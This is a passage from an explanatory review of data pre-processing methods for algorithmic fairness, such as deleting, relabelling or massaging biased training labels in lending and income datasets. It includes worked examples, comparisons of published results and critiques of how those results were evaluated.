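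Filtering helped more after methods that equalise the groups' rates of favourable labels without enlarging the dataset. When filtering followed it, the version that selects records at random ranked first on equal opportunity, both with one protected attribute and with two. Without filtering, it ranked second both times and slightly higher on accuracy than with filtering, so most of the benefit seems to come from the sampling.

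Filtering removed up to half of the training records in COMPAS when it followed two other methods, which favour records near the decision boundary. The complete Fair-SMOTE procedure never removed more than 13 percent.

Heidarpour Shahrezaei and colleagues conclude that filtering reliably improves fairness on unmodified data but not after every kind of sampling. An analyst who has already balanced the data should therefore compare models trained with and without filtering before adopting it.

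### Choosing records by their influence

An analyst can look for the records that cause a model to discriminate, instead of removing everyone in a certain range as the flip test does. *Removing biased data to improve fairness and accuracy* (Verma, Ernst and Just, 2021) looks for these records with influence functions, which estimate how much each training record contributed to a prediction.

1. Train a model on all the records.
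2. Generate random pairs of people who differ only in the protected attribute, and keep the pairs for which the predictions differ.
3. In each of these pairs, treat the person about whom the model is less confident as the one it treated unfairly.
4. Rank the training records by their influence on the predictions for these people.
5. Delete the top 1 percent, retrain the model and test it on new pairs. Continue with the next 1 percent until the share of differing predictions stops falling.

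A record's influence depends on its label as well as its attributes. Unlike the flip test, this method can therefore distinguish between two applicants with the same finances, such as C, whom the bank refused, and F, whom it accepted.

An invented dataset of seven loan decisions shows why the number of deletions matters. A model trained on all seven gave different predictions for 26 percent of 700 pairs. Deleting the highest-ranked record, that of a Black applicant with a high income whom the bank had refused, reduced this to one pair. The next record was also that of a Black applicant with a high income, but this applicant had received a loan. Deleting it as well raised the share to 16 percent, so the method stops after the first deletion.

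Verma and colleagues tested neural networks on eight tasks from six datasets, with 240 combinations of settings and data splits for each task. The table shows average results for the least discriminatory model in each task.

| Training method | Pairs with different predictions | Accuracy | Statistical parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 4.7% | 81% | 21 points |
| Protected attribute removed | 0% | 85% | 13 points |
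| Influential records removed | 0% | 87% | 13 points |

Removing the protected attribute guarantees a score of 0 percent in the first column. It also achieved most of the gain in accuracy and the same average gap between groups, without deleting any records. Verma and colleagues' method had a clearer advantage when the paired people could also differ by up to 10 percent on numerical attributes. Predictions then differed in 0.65 percent of pairs, compared with 1.2 percent after removing the protected attribute.

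The method reduced statistical disparity on average, but the gap widened in three of the eight tasks, contrary to the paper's claim that the method always reduces it. On German credit, for example, the gap rose from 1.6 to 9.8 points.

The accuracy figures may also be misleading. Verma and colleagues wanted to avoid rewarding models for reproducing biased decisions, so they deleted from the test data every record that any of the 240 runs had removed from its training data. All the methods were tested on the same remaining records, but their own method had chosen which ones to delete, and it may have deleted many that were simply hard to predict. One of their models predicted which COMPAS defendants would reoffend with 100 percent accuracy, compared with 64 percent for the ordinary logistic regression in the Fair-SMOTE experiments. The perfect score suggests that mostly easy cases remained.

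### Scoring each record against similar people

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *AIM*, return to comparing real people. They score a refused woman by the share of similar men who got the loan, giving more weight to men who resemble her closely and whose own outcomes are credible. A man's outcome is credible if similar men received the same one.

bias score = Σ (similarity × credibility, for similar men with the opposite outcome) / Σ (similarity × credibility, for all similar men)

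For example, suppose a bank refused a woman and three men are equally similar to her. The bank accepted two of the men, with credibility 0.9 each, and refused the third, with credibility 0.3. Her score is 1.8/2.1 = 0.86, compared with 0.67 if all three men counted equally. Weighting by credibility reduces the effect of unusual decisions and errors in the data.

To measure similarity, the method first links people whose numerical attributes are all within a set distance and who differ on at most a set number of categories. It then simulates a random walk along these links that keeps returning to the starting person. The method treats the people visited most often as the most similar to that person.

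One of their examples from Adult shows how this can go wrong. A woman with a low recorded income had a bias score of 0.996, about half of which came from two men with high incomes. All three were married professionals with a bachelor's degree who worked 45 hours a week, but the men had capital gains of $7,298 and she had $5,013. The method treated this difference as minor, which an auditor might dispute.

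#### Removing the highest scores

The method deletes the records with the highest scores, but only from one group. If most labels are unfavourable, as in Adult, it deletes records with unfavourable labels from the disadvantaged group. If most labels are favourable, it deletes records with favourable labels from the advantaged group. Either choice brings the groups' rates of favourable labels closer together.

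After the flagged records were deleted from the Adult training data, flipping a person's sex left the prediction unchanged for 98.2 percent of people, up from 93.9 percent. Accuracy fell slightly, from 84.4 to 83.7 percent. The difference in error rates between men and women shrank from 11.6 to 7.3 percentage points, but it varied so much between the five test splits that this improvement is uncertain.

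Liu and colleagues also deleted the same number of COMPAS records at random, which did not make the model fairer. This shows that a smaller dataset alone does not explain the effect, but not that the bias scores explain it, because the random deletions came from the whole dataset. A stricter control would delete random records with the same label and from the same group as the flagged ones, since that also evens out the groups' label rates.

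They also tested the scores on simulated data, where they knew which records were biased. The method classified 97.0 to 99.8 percent of the records correctly. In some of these datasets, however, they had reversed a random 10 percent of one group's labels, so a method that flagged nobody would have been right for 90 percent of that group. Lenders's objection that randomly changed labels are too simple applies here too.

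### Comparison with methods that keep the records

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, compared 17 methods, including Fairway and Fair-SMOTE. They tested the methods on eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute with seven kinds of model, four of them neural networks, and repeated each experiment 50 times. Across all the methods, fairness improved significantly in 46 percent of cases, predictive performance fell significantly in 53 percent, and both got worse in a quarter.

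The table shows each method's average rank, where 1 is best. Learning fair representations is a method that transforms the data to hide information about the protected attribute.

| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Statistical parity | Average odds | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairway | 2 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Fair-SMOTE | 9 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reweighing | 4 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
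| Learning fair representations | 14 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Fairway preserved accuracy better than almost any other method but was only average on fairness. Neither Fairway nor Fair-SMOTE was among the seven methods that significantly improved fairness in more than half of the cases. Reweighing, which keeps every record, ranked higher than both on all three fairness measures in the table. No method was best in every case, and even the one with the best overall trade-offs beat the others in only 30 percent of cases.

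Chen and colleagues judged these trade-offs against a deliberately crude baseline, which replaces a random share of the original model's predictions with the most common label. As that share grows, both the gap between groups and the model's usefulness shrink. Any worthwhile method should lose less performance than this baseline for the same gain in fairness.

The same comparison works for Fair-SMOTE's results on Adult. The original model had an accuracy of 0.83 and a statistical parity difference of 0.21, while predicting a low income for everyone gives 0.76 and 0. Replacing about 86 percent of the model's predictions with "low income" would reduce the gap to 0.03 and leave an accuracy of 0.77. Fair-SMOTE reached the same gap with a lower accuracy, 0.73, but its balanced accuracy is much higher than this crude baseline's, at 0.73 against about 0.53. Fair-SMOTE is therefore a poor choice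 if all errors matter equally, but a good one if finding the high earners matters as much as recognising everyone else.

### Testing against the same suspect labels

All of these studies except Verma and colleagues' measure accuracy by agreement with the original labels, which is a problem for methods that assume some of those labels are wrong. Chakraborty and colleagues treat 11 percent of the labels in Adult as biased by sex, but they leave the test data unchanged. By their own account, then, about 11 percent of the test labels are biased, and the final model loses accuracy whenever it corrects one.

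The results can be misleading. Suppose a bank has 100 male and 100 female applicants, and half of each group deserve a loan. The bank lends to all 50 deserving men but only 40 of the deserving women, and refuses everyone else. One of two models copies the bank's decisions exactly, while the other identifies everyone who deserves a loan.

| Measure | Model that copies the bank | Model that is always right |
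|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the bank's labels | 100% | 95% |
| Accuracy on the correct labels | 95% | 100% |
| Statistical parity difference | −0.10 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity difference, bank's labels | 0 | 0 |
| Average odds difference, bank's labels | 0 | +0.08 |

Measured against the bank's labels, the biased model has perfect accuracy and an average odds difference of zero, while the correct model appears to favour women. Only statistical parity, which ignores the labels, shows the bias.

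*A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) found the same conflict in an experiment with known errors. The researchers changed up to 45 percent of the labels in a minority group and trained models to have equal error rates across groups. This did not recover the best possible classifier, because even that classifier appears to have unequal error rates when one group's labels contain more errors than the other's.

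Several papers therefore question the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy. *How to be fair?* (2024) calls it false because researchers measure both on data they assume to be biased. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) argues that a fairer model's lower accuracy is unsurprising if accuracy partly measures agreement with past unfairness. According to *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), papers on fairness often admit that labels may be biased but rarely measure how biased they are.

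Student data with both biased and unbiased labels support this criticism. *ABCFair* reports that, among models trained on the biased labels, the fairer ones were less accurate when tested on biased labels but more accurate when tested on unbiased labels.

Accuracy may therefore fall after filtering partly because the model repeats fewer biased decisions. But it would also fall if filtering had deleted sound and useful records, and we can't use the original labels to tell these two causes apart. The results for statistical parity and disparate impact in Heidarpour Shahrezaei and colleagues' study are more secure, because these measures don't use the test labels. They show that filtering often brings the groups' rates of favourable predictions closer together, but not that the right people receive those predictions.

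Biased labels do the most harm to members of the disadvantaged group who deserve a favourable prediction. When *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reversed favourable labels in that group, the trained models recognised fewer of these people. A successful repair should raise the group's recall, measured on correct labels. Filtering does not repair this harm if it narrows the gap between groups by lowering recall for everyone. Researchers could test for a repair directly on the student data by filtering the volunteers' labels, retraining the model and counting how many of the boys and girls who passed the exam it recognises.

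## Correcting the flagged records instead of deleting them

Because the flip test flags people near the decision boundary, deleting their records leaves the final model with few examples of the applicants who are hardest to judge. In *Trusting Fair Data*, Duong and Conrad (2024) object that deletion may discard relevant data. They add that removing a whole group can improve measured fairness, although a dataset that leaves a group out cannot be called fair.

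Relabelling keeps the applicant's information and changes the recorded decision. It requires a stronger claim than deletion, because an analyst who changes a refusal to a loan asserts that the bank should have lent, rather than just doubting the refusal. Lending records rarely show whether the bank should have lent, because it never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fair-OBNC* that developers often store the decision as the label in such cases, which passes any bias on to the next model.

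### Turning flagged refusals into grants

When their neighbour comparison flags a refused woman, Luong and colleagues change her label from refused to granted. They leave every other label unchanged, including all the men's, and train a new classifier on the corrected data.

They tried this on the Adult dataset, with non-white people as the protected group and a low income as the "refusal". With logistic regression, the rate of flagged refusals fell from 6.61 to 0.61 percent, while accuracy fell only from 85.28 to 84.70 percent.

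However, Luong and colleagues changed the labels of people with high values of diff(r), trained a model on the changed labels and then used diff(r) again to score the result. This shows that a logistic regression can learn the corrected pattern with little loss of accuracy, but not that the corrections were right. If the comparison had left out a relevant attribute, it would have changed correct labels, and the score could have improved just as much. Lenders's test on students is better evidence for the method because the real exam results were not used to choose the corrections.

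### Discarding doubtful labels and predicting new ones

Chakraborty and colleagues first tried having online workers relabel their datasets, but gave up because judging loan files, criminal records and medical data takes expertise. Fair-SSL instead uses semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labelled records and labels the rest.

1. Fair-SSL keeps a recorded decision only if the women's model and the men's model both predict it.
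2. It selects 10 percent of these trusted records, with equal numbers of men and women with each label.
3. It removes the labels from all the other training records.
4. It trains a model on the small set and predicts the missing labels. Records that the model predicts with more than 70 percent confidence join the training set with their predicted labels, and the step repeats.
5. It balances the data with synthetic records, as Fair-SMOTE does, and trains the final model.

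Step 4 describes self-training, the simplest of the four techniques they tested. Two others spread labels between similar records in a network, and the fourth trains one model per attribute and takes a majority vote. The table shows the results for logistic regression on the Adult dataset by sex, and its last row gives the range across the four techniques.

| Training data | Recall | False alarms | Accuracy | Statistical parity difference | Equal opportunity difference |
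|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Fair-SMOTE | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Fair-SSL | 0.71–0.76 | 0.31–0.39 | 0.62–0.71 | 0.03–0.07 | 0.03–0.04 |

Fair-SSL narrowed the gaps about as much as Fair-SMOTE but produced more false alarms. On COMPAS, with sex as the protected attribute, it narrowed the gaps, but recall fell from 0.67 to between 0.42 and 0.52. Across ten datasets, three classifiers and nine measures, Fair-SSL tied with Fair-SMOTE in 275 of 324 comparisons, did better in 19 and did worse in 30. Against Fairway, its recall was better in ten of 36 comparisons and worse in two, but its false alarm rate was worse in 17.

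Chakraborty and colleagues present Fair-SSL's main advantage as that it "requires only 10% of the labeled training data". But step 1 uses every recorded decision to train the two models and then to check their predictions, so an analyst with only a tenth of the labels could not carry it out. The experiments also include no version that starts from a random 10 percent of the labels, and Fair-SSL shares its balancing step with Fair-SMOTE, so the choice of trusted labels may contribute little to the fairness gains.

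#### A model that confirms itself

The new labels for the disputed cases depend on the two group models, because the trusted set cannot contain a decision that contradicts them. Both models predict a loan for J, whom the bank refused, and for everyone else with her finances. Fair-SSL keeps the grants among these people and discards the refusals, so a model trained on the remaining records will tend to grant J a loan. It would do the same if the bank had refused her for a good reason that the file omits.

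Fair-SSL keeps biased labels as trusted when both models have learned the same bias. For example, if a bank refuses everyone from certain neighbourhoods, both models will learn to predict those refusals, and Fair-SSL will keep them.

Where the two models disagree, as they do about K, no trusted labels exist, so the new model has to extrapolate from people on either side. If it never becomes more than 70 percent confident about K, self-training leaves her out of the final training data, which amounts to deleting her record.

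Chakraborty and colleagues suggested a simpler correction for Fairway, in case deletion removed too many records or damaged the predictions. Each flagged person would get the majority label among their k nearest neighbours. The researchers did not test this correction. A flag depends only on a person's other attributes, so a flagged person's closest neighbours will often be flagged too. A vote that includes neighbours of the same sex could also repeat the bias it is meant to correct.

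### Massaging the labels to equalise group rates

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, change labels without first deciding which individual decisions were biased. Their method, massaging, uses a model to rank people by their predicted chance of a favourable label. It then changes the highest-ranked refused women to grants and the same number of the lowest-ranked accepted men to refusals. The number of swaps that closes the gap is

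M = (men's rate − women's rate) × (number of women × number of men) / number of people

Swapping labels in pairs keeps the total number of grants the same, which suits a bank that can fund only a limited number of loans. The Adult dataset has 16,192 women, 32,650 men and a gap of 19.45 percentage points, so M is about 2,100. Massaging would change about 4,200 income labels, or 8.6 percent of the total, and would more than double the number of women recorded as high earners.

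Kamiran and Calders start with people near the boundary to limit the loss of accuracy, so massaging promotes the refused women with the strongest applications first. In the earlier example of five groups, these women's refusals were the most likely to be biased, but the flip test missed them.

Relabelling records to close one gap in acceptance rates can widen another. In an example from Kamiran and Calders, an employer accepts four of five men and two of five women. Swapping the labels of one accepted man and one rejected woman makes this three of five for each sex. But the woman is a native of the country and the man is not, so the swap raises the number of natives accepted from five of six to all six and lowers the number of non-natives accepted from one of four to none.

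### One dataset, three training sets

The ten invented loan applicants below show how the methods differ. The proxy classifier predicts a loan for women with incomes of at least 45 and men with incomes of at least 34, which matches all ten decisions. The neighbour correction uses one neighbour of each sex and does not account for chance.

| Applicant | Income | Bank's decision | Deletion | Neighbour correction | Massaging |
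|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 29 | refused | refused | refused | refused |
| Woman | 37 | refused | deleted | **granted** | refused |
| Woman | 42 | refused | deleted | **granted** | **granted** |
| Woman | 48 | granted | granted | granted | granted |
| Woman | 55 | granted | granted | granted | granted |
| Man | 30 | refused | refused | refused | refused |
| Man | 38 | granted | deleted | granted | **refused** |
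| Man | 43 | granted | deleted | granted | granted |
| Man | 47 | granted | granted | granted | granted |
| Man | 54 | granted | granted | granted | granted |

Each method equalises the loan rates of men and women and produces a training set in which income alone separates grants from refusals. The income required for a loan differs between the methods.

- After deletion, the boundary could lie anywhere between 30 and 47. A decision tree that puts it halfway would require 38.5.
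- After the neighbour correction, the boundary lies between 30 and 37, and the tree would require 33.5. Women now face the standard that the bank applied to men, and the number of grants rises from six to eight.
- After massaging, the boundary lies between 38 and 42, and the tree would require 40. The standard becomes easier for women and harder for men, and the number of grants stays at six.

A new applicant with an income of 39 would get a loan under the first two models but not the third. Choosing between the methods therefore partly means deciding whether the bank was too strict with women or too lenient with men, which we cannot determine from the records alone.

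### Correcting errors that researchers planted

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested relabelling on errors they had created. Their data describe applications to open bank accounts, each labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. They shuffled the age column so that age was unrelated to everything else, then changed labels at random among applicants aged 50 or over. In one version, they falsely labelled 20 percent of the legitimate older applicants as fraudulent. The two age groups are about equal in size, so this made roughly 10 percent of all the labels wrong.

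They compared three correction methods: massaging, ordering-based noise correction (OBNC), and Fair-OBNC, their own version of OBNC. OBNC trains many classifiers and changes the labels that most of them contradict. Fair-OBNC trains the classifiers without age and changes a label only if doing so narrows the gap between the groups, stopping once the gap is small enough.

| | Older applicants with a false fraud label | Younger applicants with a false fraud label | All labels correct |
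|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 20% | 0% | about 90% |
| OBNC | 17% | 19% | 81% |
| Massaging | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Fair-OBNC | 11% | 4% | 92% |

The first two columns give shares of the legitimate applicants in each group. Massaging halved the false labels among older people but gave false labels to an equal share of younger people, so the labels were no more accurate overall than before. Massaging assumes that the true rates lie between the two recorded ones, but here all the errors were in one group. Fair-OBNC did better but left more than half of the false labels in place.

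Oliveira e Silva and colleagues treated as fraudulent the 1 percent of applicants that each model scored highest. For the model trained on the massaged labels, everyone in that 1 percent was under 50, even though the training data had equal fraud rates across age groups, because the model gave its highest scores to people like those whose labels had changed. *Achieving non-discrimination in prediction* (2017) explains that this can happen because a classifier makes errors of its own, which may fall more heavily on one group. It therefore proposes correcting the data first and then adjusting the classifier.

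*GFLC* (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025) adds a network that links each record to its nearest neighbours, and treats a label as more suspect when it conflicts with theirs. Sulaiman and Roy report a better balance of fairness and performance than Fair-OBNC achieves, especially when many labels are wrong.

### Comparing deletion with relabelling

In one of the closest comparisons, Kamiran and Calders tested massaging alongside preferential sampling, which changes no labels. Near the decision boundary, preferential sampling deletes refused women and accepted men and duplicates accepted women and refused men. On Adult, the two methods gave the best combinations of accuracy and equal rates. With a decision tree, for example, preferential sampling reduced the gap in predictions from 16.48 to 3.32 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 86.05 to 84.3 percent.

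The example of the ten applicants suggests why the two methods perform alike. Preferential sampling would delete the woman with 42 and the man with 38, the same two people whose labels massaging changes, and would duplicate the woman with 48 and the man with 30. The boundary would then lie between 37 and 43, and the midpoint would again be 40.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues likewise found Fair-OBNC about as fair as a method that randomly resamples the data to equalise the groups' rates, but Fair-OBNC did better when 10 percent of the labels in the affected group were wrong. Models trained with either method detected slightly less fraud than a model trained on the uncorrected data.

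A more drastic deletion, leaving the whole disadvantaged group out of training, can also work. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports that this can produce a fairer model when even a modest share of the group's favourable labels is wrong. A model trained on only the five men above would set its boundary between 30 and 38, almost the same standard as the neighbour correction. Duong and Conrad warn against this practice, and it would fail if an attribute such as work history meant something different for women.

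Sometimes neither flipping nor removing suspect labels helps. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026), which is not about discrimination, tested both. It measured the probability that a model ranks an app Google removed above one Google did not remove. With 100,000 training records, the baseline was 0.794. Flipping 11,120 suspect labels left it at 0.794, flipping 13,395 lowered it to 0.789, and one of the stricter removal settings gave 0.788.

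#### Correcting without reference to groups

In *iFlipper*, Zhang, Tae and Park (2022) look for the smallest number of label changes that leaves few pairs of similar people with different labels. They report better individual fairness and accuracy than other methods that alter the training data. But their rule doesn't identify which of two conflicting labels is wrong, so it could resolve the conflict between C, the refused woman, and F, the accepted man with the same finances, by changing C's label to accepted or F's to refused.

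#### Correcting the terms of a loan

Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-Binary Treatment Discrimination*, correct loan terms, not just yes-or-no decisions. They use a causal model to estimate the terms each woman would have received as a man, and how those terms would have affected the outcome. Both estimates replace the original values in the training data. In mortgage records from New York, the median woman's loan would have been about $29,000 larger.

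Men's terms would not help every woman. In the German credit data, the model estimates that giving women these terms would turn 2 percent of their defaults into repaid loans but 3.5 percent of their repaid loans into defaults. The estimates assume that no hidden factor affects both the terms and the outcome. An analyst with only a file of past refusals cannot test them, but Majumdar and colleagues point out that a bank can, because it controls its own terms and could offer the corrected ones to a small group of borrowers.

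### Leaving the labels alone

*FairMask* changes the protected attribute instead of the decision. The developer trains the main classifier on the original data, with sex as an input, and trains a second model to predict sex from the other attributes. When a new person applies, the classifier receives the predicted sex in place of the real one. For example, it may receive "male" for a woman who works long hours. The bank also does not have to ask applicants their sex.

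With a random forest on the Adult dataset and sex as the protected attribute, FairMask reduced the statistical parity difference from 18 to 10 percentage points and the equal opportunity difference from 24 to 6, while accuracy stayed at 83 percent. On COMPAS, with race as the protected attribute, these differences fell only from 14 to 13 points and from 10 to 8.

Flipping the protected attribute no longer changed anyone's prediction on any dataset, because the classifier is designed never to see the real attribute. But it still penalizes people whose other attributes look typical of a woman. This includes most women with typical attributes and some men.

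FairMask also leaves biased decisions in the training data. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* argues more generally that constraints on a model's predictions cannot address errors in its training labels.

### The legal objection

Kamiran and Calders show that the most accurate way to equalise loan rates between men and women is to give them different cut-offs. They reject this method because using sex at prediction time may amount to "reverse discrimination", which is a risk for anyone legally accountable for the decisions. A difference in treatment can be unlawful even when statistics support it. They cite a 2011 European Court of Justice ruling that stopped insurers from charging women less than men, even though male drivers have more accidents.

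With relabelling, the bank uses sex when it prepares the training data rather than when it makes predictions. The refused woman still does not get her loan and the accepted man keeps his, but the changed labels affect decisions about later applicants. Kamiran and Calders's condition covers only prediction, so it does not determine whether a bank may change its training labels according to sex.

The answer may depend on the reason for each change. Luong and colleagues change a label because the bank treated one woman's closest counterparts differently, and an auditor can examine those files. Massaging needs only a gap between two groups' approval rates. It would record the loan to the man with an income of 38 as a refusal, although nobody had found anything wrong with the decision.
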